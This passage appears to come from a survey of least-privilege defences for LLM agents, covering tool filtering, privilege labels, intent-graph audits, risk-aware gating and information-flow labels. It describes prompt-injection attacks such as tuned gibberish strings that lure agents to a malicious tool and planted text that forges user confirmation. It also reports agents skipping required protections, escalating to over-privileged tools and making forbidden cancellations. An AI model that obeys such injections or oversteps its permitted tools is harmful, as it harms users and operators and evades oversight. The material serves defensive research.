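An attacker could also cause these failures deliberately. If the attacker shares a request quota with the agent, they could use it up so that the agent's scan fails while the upload service still works. A filter that looks for planted instructions would have nothing to catch. This makes outside attacks harder to distinguish from overreach, because the attacker causes the failure but the agent decides how to respond.

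Agents also skipped the protection in 84 of 251 fault-free runs (33.5%). GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection in response to a fault, but only because it usually ignored the requirement from the start, as it did in 25 of 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs under the same conditions. The models differ so much that the average is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. Several of the seven also date from 2024 or 2025.

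Some models dropped the protection more often when the service failed repeatedly. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it failed three times, while Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Clearer error messages did not reliably help. In 68 runs, agents kept planning the unprotected action after a verification tool had correctly told them that the protection was missing. A check outside the model that refused unprotected actions stopped every such violation. A later section covers these checks.

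### Labelling tools by privilege

Telling an agent how powerful each tool is might help it choose better. Parkinson and colleagues tested this on eight models by adding a short note to every tool description, giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a "cost" from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the user wants to change an employee's manager. The standard personnel tool is labeled "write, cost 3/10", and a tool that edits the company database directly, skipping the usual checks, is labeled "administer, cost 8/10".

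They also tested instructing the agent to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry at the same privilege level after an error. The agent could ignore both the labels and the instruction. In the table, "early escalation" is the over-privileged use rate, and "safe completion" is the share of scenarios the agent finished without any higher-privilege tool. Each cell gives the results without labels or the instruction, with labels only, and with both.

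| Model | Early escalation | Safe completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63% / 48% / 7% | 12% / 14% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% / 19% / 3% | 19% / 22% / 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 19% / 6% / 1% | 4% / 6% / 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% / 6% / 2% | 6% / 14% / 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% / 2% / 0% | 51% / 52% / 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% / 1% / 1% | 12% / 15% / 20% |

Labels alone reduced early escalation by as much as 19.3 percentage points, but for most models they hardly changed safe completion. This is because a move to a stronger tool no longer counts as over-privileged once an agent has tried all three lower-privilege tools, even though each of the three would have worked on a second call. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without labels, it tried one standard tool and then escalated to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools and then used the same powerful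 tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

The reduction in early escalation came from the information about privilege, not from the extra text. A note in the same format giving each tool's response time did not lower early escalation in any of the eight models, and raised it by 12.1 points in DeepSeek. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the privilege scores were replaced with random numbers. However, random errors are a mild test. A malicious tool provider would label its own tool as harmless, so labels are useful only if they come from someone the operator trusts.

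Two agents look good on escalation alone but less so on safe completion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated because it usually tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped. This is cautious, but it leaves the user with an unfinished task. The instruction alone raised its safe completion to 30%, more than the instruction and labels did together. Labels cut Llama-3.1-8B's early escalation from 12.9% to 3.9%, but its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it responded to errors by calling tools that did not exist.

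### Attacks on agents with powerful tools

An outside attacker can try to misuse the same tools. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes GrantBox, a test built from ten working MCP servers with a total of 122 tools. The tools manage cloud machines, databases, email, files and code, and they run in a container that the testers can reset after an attack. A language model wrote 100 legitimate requests, which need an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. The model included a plausible reason in each malicious request so that the request would fit the surrounding work.

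The researchers paired every legitimate request with five randomly chosen attacks, for 500 cases per model in each of two modes. In the first mode, the agent chooses each action after seeing the last result. In the second, it writes a complete plan before it starts. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Step by step | Plan first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
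| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because the agent had settled on its task before it read the attacker's text. In most settings, the most successful attacks tampered with the user's workspace, for example by marking unfinished tasks as done. Agents were somewhat less likely to destroy data or disrupt infrastructure, especially when they had a plan, and sometimes asked for confirmation.

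These rates are very high, but the agents had no added defences, and the 500 cases reuse the same 50 attacks, so they are less varied than 500 separate attacks would be. The test shows that attackers could misuse powerful tools in this setting. Because it had no condition with fewer or weaker tools, it cannot show how much of the attackers' success came from the number or strength of the tools.

### Are more capable models easier to misdirect?

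Zhang and colleagues also concluded that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they are better at following complex instructions. AgentDojo raised the same idea in 2024. Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from four models, and mostly from the step-by-step mode. When the agents planned first, GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate and DeepSeek-v3 the highest.

Larger comparisons do not support a general rule. In a public competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) compared attack success with scores on a difficult science test. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). The model's family and training appeared to matter more. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models with injections in web pages. Small models were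 the most susceptible, at 4.2%, compared with 0.6% for closed commercial models.

Other results show the opposite or no clear pattern. *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models, reports attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Among small open models, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found Qwen3-4B easier to attack than Gemma3-4B but better at ordinary tasks. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), plain injected commands succeeded 13.4% of the time overall on the small Llama-3.1-8B. On every other model, they succeeded at most 0.1% of the time for each attack goal.

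The design of the attack seems to matter at least as much as the model's capability. GPT-5 carried out the attacker's goal in 90.2% of step-by-step cases in GrantBox and 26.3% of cases in INFUSE, but it took the harmful action at a rate of only 1% to 3% in the public competition. A developer can't infer an agent's resistance to attack from its general ability or from a single benchmark.

### When more tools made an attack fail

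Adding tools can even hinder an attacker. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a malicious tool disguised as a translation utility. Its description tells agents to call it whenever they meet corrupted text. The attacker then plants a string that looks like gibberish where another tool will retrieve it. A search program has tuned the string by replacing one token (a short piece of text) at a time, so that the model starts reasoning about a decoding error, which leads it to the malicious tool.

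The researchers tuned one string for an agent with three tools, then tried it unchanged on agents with more. They also tuned new strings for the larger sets. Each result covers six runs, with the gibberish appearing at a different point in the task each time:

| Tools available | Old string, unchanged | String tuned for the larger set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
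| 8 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 20 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The extra tool descriptions changed the text around the planted string, and the old string no longer worked. This is weak protection, since an attacker who can guess the size of the tool set can tune the string again. The experiment was also very small, with one 7-billion-parameter model and one task. It counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent calls the attacker's own tool, so how much authority the other tools have doesn't affect the score.

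Showing the agent fewer tools helped in another small test, for a more direct reason. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) ran one agent on six tasks and measured an attack success rate of 14.8% with ordinary tool calling. When a second model chose which tools to show, leaving an average of about 2.4, the rate was zero over 108 runs. The tools the attacker needed were usually missing, so the agent could not have carried out the attack. The benefit came from which tools were absent, and a short list that still included a shell or an email tool might have given no protection.

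Tool access also has mixed effects on jailbreaks, in which the user tries to persuade the model to do harm. In *AJAR* (2026), giving the target model tools made two attacks less successful and a third more successful.

No large experiment seems to have varied only the range of an agent's tools while keeping the model, task and attack fixed. The test with the unchanged string comes closest, but it has six runs per condition and does not account for what the added tools can do. *Beyond Plain MCP* added a second model to choose the tools, so the number of tools offered was not the only change. A better experiment would run the same attacks on the same agent with three sets of tools: those the task needs, those plus a dozen harmless ones, and those plus a single powerful one. Comparing the first two sets would isolate the effect of the number of tools, and comparing the first and third would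 show the effect of giving the agent more authority.

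## Hiding tools a task does not need

The simplest way to choose which tools to hide is a fixed allowlist, which a developer writes before deployment. The airline agent's twelve tools are one example. Such a list has to cover every task the agent might get, so the agent can still cancel bookings when a customer only wants a departure time. Alternatively, a model can choose the tools for each request, before the agent opens any email or web page. The system can also update the list of tools after every call, so that the agent sees only what the next step needs.

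Waiting until later in a task to choose which tools the agent sees can make the list shorter. But by then the agent has read text from untrusted sources, which gives an attacker a chance to influence the choice.

### Removing a tool and forbidding it

A developer could also leave every tool in place and tell the agent which ones it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with removing the rest. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, each with a label such as "payments" or "analytics". Each agent's role allowed it to use tools with one label. All 200 requests called for something outside the agent's role. In one, a user claiming to be the CFO told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

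The models saw between 71 and 182 tools at a time, except in the filtered condition. There, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) returned only the tools for the agent's role. These are the shares of requests for which the model chose a tool outside its role:

| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, allowlist in the prompt | Filtered tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
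| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The range from 48.5% to 68.5% comes from models that had no instructions against using these tools. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites it as the result of prompt-only control, and the abstract of Uppala's paper also implies that the models had such instructions. The middle column shows the prompt's effect. Telling the models to call only the tools on a permitted list cut the rate to 4% for Llama but did little for Qwen.

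The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. It can still write a hidden tool's name if it guesses the name or finds it in planted text. Uppala's proxy therefore checks the agent's role again when a call arrives and refuses calls to tools outside that role. Without this check, an attacker who knew a tool's name could get around the filter. The security therefore comes from refusing the call, while hiding the tool mainly saves the model from considering it. Hiding tools also shortens the prompt. Uppala estimates that a prompt listing 500 permitted tools would take about 25,000 tokens. The proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to return the tool list.

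The middle column probably overstates how often some models would break the rule in normal use, because the test forced them to call a tool. Uppala also ran 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and let the models decline to call one. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku made no call in 99 of them. Qwen made no call in 35, and in 86 when the proxy removed the tools that were not permitted.

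Filtering had no consistent effect on legitimate work. Compared with the prompt, it raised Llama's success rate on 140 permitted requests from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Claude Haiku's stayed near 19% under both.

In this study, the attacker was the person making the request, so the results do not measure prompt injection through documents. The filter also chose tools by role, so it would show the refund tool to an agent allowed to handle payments even when someone asked only for a balance.

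### Choosing the menu before reading anything

AgentDojo includes a defence called a tool filter. Before reading any outside data, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools, picks the tools it expects to need, and loses access to the rest. For a request to summarise the user's emails, the model might keep only the tool that reads email. If one of those emails contains a hidden instruction to send a message, the agent cannot follow it because it has no tool for sending messages.

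Debenedetti and colleagues found that the filter lowered attack success to 7.5% for an agent built on GPT-4o. It did well because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require writing, such as sending an email. They also identified several situations in which it fails:

- In 17% of the test cases, the tools the user's task needs are enough to carry out the attack.
- Sometimes the agent cannot know what it will need until it has seen the result of an earlier call.
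- If a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, planted text can tell it to wait for a task that brings the right tool.

Tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance are a serious problem for this defense. *AgentDyn* reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, while all 60 of its own tasks do. In one scenario, a bank transfer above $500 triggers a one-time password, which the bank sends by email. A model choosing tools for a bank transfer may leave out the email tool because it seems unnecessary, and the agent then cannot get the password it needs to continue.

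With the filter, the share of these tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed fell from 53.3% to 8.3%, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 60.0% to 1.7%. Attack success on the GPT-4o agent also fell, from 37.8% to 4.2%, but the agent completed too few tasks to be of much use.

AgentDojo and AgentDyn are close to opposite extremes, and most real work probably lies between them. *VeriGrey* (2026) added a tool filter to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and tested it with injected prompts. The filter stopped many attacks, though five of the attacker's tasks still succeeded. The agent produced a software patch every time, with or without the filter. This suggests that a filter can suit coding agents, although producing a patch does not show that the patch is correct.

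### Recalculating the menu at every step

A system can handle changing needs by choosing the menu of tools again after each call. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) does this with a short contract for each tool, which lists the facts the tool requires (its preconditions) and the facts it produces (its effects). The system records the facts it has so far, called the state. It then searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from the state to the user's goal, and shows the agent only the next tool in that sequence.

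Suppose a user wants to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 pm. The tool that updates an event requires the event's ID, which the agent first has to find with the search tool. The agent therefore gets only the search tool at first, and only the update tool once it has the ID. It never gets the tools for creating or deleting events, although those are calendar tools too.

Babu and Iyer tested this on 102 calendar, email and file tasks with 100 simulated tools and four models. There was no attacker, so the test measured only the agents' own mistakes.

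| Tools shown at each step | Average number shown | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
| All whose preconditions hold | 5.7 | 65% | 4,354 |
| Next tool on the shortest path | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

Choosing a short list of tools by keyword worked worse than not filtering at all, because the list often left out the tool the agent needed. Choosing tools by their preconditions and effects worked much better, but the test made this easy. Each task had one intended sequence of tools, and the researchers had written the contracts and stated the goal in the form the filter needed. Because the model saw only the correct tool, it had little to do except fill in the arguments. The method would be harder to apply to an open-ended request such as "sort out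 my inbox", which has no clear final state.

Hiding unneeded tools helped the weakest model most. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from completing 48% of tasks to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible. For a strong model, the main benefit in this test was lower cost.

### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

The shortest path to a goal can include a dangerous tool. In a second paper, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) add two items to each contract and call the result Risk-Aware Causal Gating. The first is a risk level. Tools that only read are low-risk, and tools that make reversible changes, such as saving a draft, are medium-risk. Tools whose effects are irreversible or reach other people, such as sending, deleting or paying, are high-risk. A tool that falls between two levels gets the higher one.

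The other addition is a list of authorisation facts that must be in the state before the agent can see a medium- or high-risk tool. The tool that sends email, for example, requires the fact "recipient confirmed". Only a trusted source, such as a confirmation from the user or a check by the system, may set these facts. A tool that copies outside text into the state may never set one.

At each step, the system chooses the menu as follows:

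1. It finds the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads to the goal.
2. It takes the next tool in that sequence. If the tool is low-risk, the agent sees it.
3. If the tool is medium- or high-risk, the agent sees it only when the state contains all of its authorisation facts.
4. If a fact is missing, the agent instead sees the lowest-risk trusted tool that can establish it. If no such tool exists, the system shows no risky tool and asks for outside help.

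The score of a sequence is

score = number of tools + λ × total risk,

where low risk counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4, and the operator chooses λ. At the default of λ = 2, one high-risk call costs 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system would rather make eight read-only calls if they reach the same goal. At λ = 0.5, a high-risk call costs only 3. The search then kept choosing short routes through tools that the agent was not yet authorised to see, and half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed.

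The same risk values give a measure of how much authority a menu exposes. Iyer and Babu count the visible tools with medium or high risk, and also add up the risk of all visible tools:

exposure = sum of risk(t) over every visible tool t.

An email assistant with six tools would score as follows:

| Tool | Risk level | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Low | 0 |
| Read | Low | 0 |
| Draft | Medium | 1 |
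| Send | High | 4 |
| Forward | High | 4 |
| Delete | High | 4 |
| Total | Four risk-bearing tools | 13 |

If the user only wants a summary, the assistant needs just the search and read tools. Neither is risk-bearing, so the exposure score is 0 when only those two are visible. If the user wants to send a reply, the send tool appears alone at one step, where the score rises to 4. The delete tool stays hidden throughout.

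The score is useful for comparing menus for the same agent, but a menu that scores 13 is not 13 times as likely to cause harm as one that scores 1. The value of 4 reflects a judgement that one irreversible action is worse than several reversible ones. The sum also ignores combinations of tools, so reading private email scores 0 whether or not the agent can send what it reads to someone else.

### What the gating experiments measured

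For the main test, Iyer and Babu wrote 80 tasks in which a high-risk tool looks useful before the agent is authorised to use it. They put three differently worded injections into each task, for 240 attacks in total, and first ran them on a simple program that follows an injection whenever the tool it names is visible. Every attack succeeded with all tools visible, 25% succeeded with the shortest-path filter, and none succeeded with risk-aware gating.

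Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and three Amazon Nova models then gave identical results. All seven made the dangerous call in 25% of attacks with the shortest-path filter and in none with risk-aware gating. They also completed every task that needed authorisation. Average token use rose from 2,101 to 2,456 per task.

The seven models' results agree to the decimal point, which reflects the test more than the models. The shortest path ran through a dangerous tool in 20 of the 80 tasks, which is exactly 25%. The experiment also forced the models to pick a tool where their software allowed it, and often offered them only one. It therefore confirms that the gate removes the tool when it should, but does not measure how well these models resist an injection when they have a choice. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves, and have yet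 to test the method on AgentDojo or another independent suite.

The guarantee depends on who can set the authorisation facts. In a further 240 attacks, the planted text could write the missing fact into the state. For example, the system might read in an email that the user has confirmed the recipient, and record this as true. The gate checks only whether the fact is present, so it opened as if the user had agreed. Attack success returned to 25%, the same as without the gate. It rose no higher because the system still hid tools that were not on the path to the user's goal.

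Real systems could easily make this mistake if a model summarises documents and updates the state in one step. Even the benchmark has a loose standard for authorisation, since reading an email can set both "recipient confirmed" and "deletion approved". Iyer and Babu specify that these facts come from verified metadata or a user's action, never from the message text, but having read a message is poor evidence that the user wants to delete it.

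### A plan that code enforces

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) leaves the tools visible but blocks calls that do not fit a plan. Before the agent reads anything, a model uses the user's request and the full list of tools to write an intent graph, which is a plan of the steps the request implies, the tools each step may use, any arguments the request fixes, and any necessary order. Ordinary code then checks every call against the graph, typically in about six microseconds. Planted text cannot add a tool to the plan because the plan already exists when the agent reads the text.

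In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event and what their email addresses are. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a hidden instruction to email an attacker, and the undefended agent obeyed it. The audit would have allowed both lookups and blocked the email, because sending email was not in the plan.

Shavit applied the audit to recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent from 2024. On 76 tasks that played no part in the design, the results were:

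| What the audit checks | Attack success | Legitimate tasks with a flagged call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45.7% | None |
| Whether the tool is in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| The tool and its arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| The full audit, including order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The full audit cut the attacks' success by about 93%, and the list of tools alone accounted for most of that reduction. The other checks stopped a few more attacks but flagged many more legitimate tasks. Some false alarms are hard to avoid when the plan is written in advance. The plans allowed an average of 4.1 tools, and at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out.

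Many of the wrongly flagged calls only looked something up in the user's own data. Shavit tried letting all such calls through, reasoning that reading does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. The full audit then blocked 23.2% of legitimate tasks instead of 31.1%, and still stopped just as many attacks at the harmful step. When Shavit also exempted the tool that fetches web pages, attack success at the harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because an agent can leak data in the address of the page it requests.

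AgentDojo's much simpler tool filter did nearly as well. On the same 76 tasks, it reduced attack success to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. Shavit estimates that agents would complete between 42% and 61% under the various forms of the audit.

These utility figures come from different kinds of test. The tool filter ran with a live agent, which could look for another way to finish when a tool was missing. The audit ran on recordings, so Shavit had to count a task as failed once the audit stopped one of its calls. Recordings may also make the audit look more secure than it is, because a live agent under attack might find another route to the attacker's goal. Shavit does not claim that the audit beats the filter. The filter is much simpler, so a developer would need results from a live agent to justify the audit's extra checks.

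### What a newer agent does to these results

Shavit tried to get live results with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The pilot used ten tasks with two injections each and began without any defence. The agent read the planted text in all 20 runs and followed it in none. Because there were no successful attacks to prevent, Shavit did not run the versions with a defence.

The 93% reduction was therefore measured on an agent that fell for nearly half of the attacks. A defence on GPT-5.2 would have far fewer successful attacks of this kind to prevent, but it could still block legitimate work. A developer who adopts a tool filter because of the older figures may be adding protection that the model already provides.

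The pilot does not prove that newer agents are safe. A model that followed injections 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of producing no failures in 20 runs. The pilot also used a well-known attack from 2024, which opens with an "important message" to the model. *AgentDyn* suggests that developers have probably trained newer models on it. In that suite, the attack succeeded 5.0% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks written for the scenario succeeded slightly more often, at 5.6% and 3.0%. GPT-5 also carried out most of the malicious requests in GrantBox, as the previous section described.

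Software that refuses every call to a hidden tool will keep refusing no matter how persuasive future attacks are, but the older experiments can no longer show how often that protection will matter.

### What hiding tools cannot stop

Hiding a tool gives no protection if another visible tool can do the same thing. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may make a blocked change by editing a file or using some other available method.

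Hiding tools can also lose its benefit if a tool stays available after the step that needed it, because text the agent reads later can still cause the agent to use it. *CreepScope* (2026) describes one model that carried out an injected action using a permission left over from earlier work. The action failed once the permission expired with its step. This was a single case, but it is a reason to update the list of available tools throughout the task rather than filter it only at the start.

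Hiding tools also does not limit what a permitted tool returns. Lee and Lee tested an agent that could query certificates of origin, trade documents with some protected fields. The registry filter correctly allowed the query tool, and the protected values reached the model in all 105 cases. When users tried to extract those values in tests with live models, the models revealed them in 54 of 219 attempts with the filter and 56 of 219 with only an instruction to protect them.

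*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that least privilege also has to cover a call's arguments, the data that comes back, and any authority the agent passes to another agent. Hiding tools controls none of these. An attacker who only wants to change the agent's answer may not need a risky tool. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with a hidden instruction to recommend that hotel, which can work on an agent that only reads.

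Tool filtering is hardest when the user's task and the attack need the same tools. In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the tools that read the bill and send the money are also enough to pay the attacker. The filter cannot hide either tool without preventing the user from paying the bill, so stopping the theft requires a check on the payee or the amount.

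## Rules and sandboxes for the tools that remain

When a task needs a tool, the developer has to limit what the agent does with it, mainly in one or more of three ways. Ordinary code can check each call's arguments and the conditions under which the agent makes it. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and refuses calls that would leak private records or act on text from an untrusted source. A sandbox (an isolated environment) can limit which files, networks and processes the agent's commands can reach.

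Rules work best when each tool does one thing, as the airline agent's tools do. A shell can delete the same file in dozens of ways, and a list of rules will probably miss some of them. Agents with a shell therefore depend more on the sandbox.

### One cancellation, step by step

Suppose the airline agent overlooks the rule against cancelling a booking that the customer has partly flown, and calls the cancellation tool. Hong and colleagues put code around such tools that checks a call before it runs. For a cancellation, the checks could be:

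1. The call names a real tool and has every required argument in the right format.
2. The customer has already logged in.
3. The booking belongs to that customer.
4. No flight in the booking has departed.
5. The customer has confirmed the cancellation in a fixed prompt, which the program displays without the model's help.

This call fails the fourth check, so the booking stays as it was and the agent gets an error message that names the rule. If the call had passed, the program could have shown the customer a fixed summary of the cancellation.

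The checks need reliable inputs. The third check compares the booking's owner with a customer number, so it is much weaker if the model can fill in any number it has seen. Taking the number from the login session would be safer.

### How many rules code can enforce

A program can only enforce a rule that someone has stated precisely, but Hong and colleagues found that 61% of the 80 agent safety tests they reviewed gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave it only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe".

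The researchers then examined the policies of two tests that do have precise rules, τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which simulates a voice assistant in a car. For a medical example, they had language models write a policy for MedAgentBench, a test of assistants that handle patient records.

| Test | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 |
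| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) need only simple measures: checking arguments against a database, enforcing a format, or using a fixed confirmation prompt or reply. For the other five, the program must track the order of calls or the flow of data.

The remaining requirements require interpretation. Some concern tone, and others forbid the agent to make things up. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably detect every such request. A developer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would frustrate a customer who asks for "something for my trouble".

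The 74% figure applies to agents with narrow jobs. All five benchmarks with precise rules for the whole agent involved domain-specific agents, and such rules would be much harder to write for an agent that can browse the web and run code.

### What the checks did to violations and utility

In the main experiment, every agent had the full policy in its prompt, and some also had the checks. The second column below gives the share of tasks in which an agent without the checks broke at least one enforceable rule.

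| Test and model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Utility, prompt only | Utility, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

The MedAgentBench agents in the table had eight specific tools. When the agent instead had two general tools and wrote its own web requests, violations rose to 39% of ordinary tasks and 78% of those with manipulative users, the highest rate in the study. These tests cover overreach and dishonest users but not indirect prompt injection, because none of them planted instructions in documents.

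With the checks in place, the violation rate is zero by design, because the program blocks every call that would break one of these rules. Hong and colleagues did not measure this rate separately, and it doesn't cover the rules that code can't enforce.

Utility was higher with the checks in every comparison. The gain on CAR-bench was statistically significant, as was the gain on MedAgentBench over the same eight tools. The two gains on τ²-bench could easily be due to chance.

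Hong and colleagues suggest a reason after reading the transcripts. Without a check, a forbidden cancellation goes through and the task ends with the database in the wrong state. When a check blocks the call, the agent learns why in time to do something else, such as explain the rule to the customer. They did not test this explanation by comparing informative error messages with refusals that give no reason.

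### Turning a written policy into rules

Writing these checks can be laborious, because a company's policy may run to many pages. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model for most of this work. For each sentence of the policy, the model selected a condition from a fixed list and the tools the condition applied to. Ordinary code then looked for rules that could not work.

By comparing each proposed rule with the list of tools and their arguments, the program found defects in 29 of 79 rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. For example, the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the lookup tools that perform the login, so the agent could never help anyone.

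A rule can also work as written but forbid the wrong thing. In the telecom setting, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a rule against requesting payment for overdue bills. Replaying recorded conversations showed that this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had gone well.

For an agent built on the open model Gemma 4 26B, the repaired airline rules cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The starting share is 36.8% if one customer confirmation can cover a whole batch of changes. For the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. These measured rates include violations that the generated rules failed to catch. The airline agent also became more likely to succeed at the same task several times in a row.

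### Checking where an argument came from

A payment limit would stop a very large theft, but it doesn't distinguish a payment to the electricity company from one to a thief. To do that, the program needs a record of who supplied the account number.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets the developer mark certain arguments, such as a payment's recipient, as protected. The developer also labels sources as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as the free text of a document. When the agent proposes a payment, the program looks up where the recipient's account number has appeared and refuses the call if the number came only from untrusted text. If the call passes this and the other checks, the agent gets a signed permit for that one action, and a second program verifies the permit just before the tool runs. In the banking example, the permit lasts 30 seconds and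 covers one payment.

| Test and model | Attack success, without and with | Utility under attack, without and with | Change in utility with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% | −2.0 points |

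Without the defence, GPT-5.4 carried out a third of the AgentDojo attacks, whereas the slightly older GPT-5.2 had carried out none of 20 attacks in Shavit's pilot. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off, which may explain part of the difference. Developers who rely on a newer model to resist injections should therefore test it with the settings they will use in practice.

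Each result comes from a single run, and nobody designed attacks specifically against this defence. The policies also drew on the benchmarks' own task descriptions, although the researchers fixed the policies before the tests. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were meant only to change the agent's written answer. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect or a field that it did not label, and a real developer could easily leave the same gaps.

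Checking sources mainly hinders tasks in which the agent has to find the right recipient by reading. Yu and colleagues tested a similar rule on AgentDojo's banking tasks, allowing payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. Attack success fell from 46.5% to zero, and utility with no attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one bill-paying task, the biller's account number appears only in the bill, so the rule blocks the legitimate payment too. In 8 of 288 cases, an injection redirected money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allows.

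Utility fell far more in the Slack tasks. Broadening one rule to check every kind of target cut the number of executed attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also cut utility from 57.1% to 14.3%. A bank could ask the customer to approve an unfamiliar payee, but an agent that needs approval for most of its messages is of little use.

### Labelling everything the agent has read

The source of one argument can be hard to establish, because a model may paraphrase a document or combine several. A stricter system assumes that everything the agent has read could affect everything it does next. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the whole conversation a label with two parts:

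L = (R, t),

where R is the set of people allowed to see the information and t is how far the system trusts it. When the agent reads something with the label (R′, t′), the new label is

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

The conversation's new label includes only the readers that both labels allow, and the lower of the two trust levels. If an agent reads a finance record that only staff may see, it can no longer email a customer, because the customer is not an allowed reader. If it then opens a public forum, its trust level drops to "suspicious", and it can no longer change internal records. Further reading can never add readers or raise the trust level.

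The system also has to check a call before it runs. One tool in the tests reads a confidential document and emails it in a single step. A check based only on what the agent has already read would allow the call, and the document would be sent. APPA works out the label that the call would produce and refuses the call.

These labels stop leaks but tend to leave an agent stuck partway through a long task. Kravchenko and colleagues add several ways to continue. A person or program with the right authority can approve one exact call. A trusted program can remove the confidential parts of a document. The agent can also read a suspicious page in a temporary copy of the conversation, which sends back only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity chosen from a list. The page's text never reaches the main conversation, though an attacker might still manipulate which severity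 is chosen.

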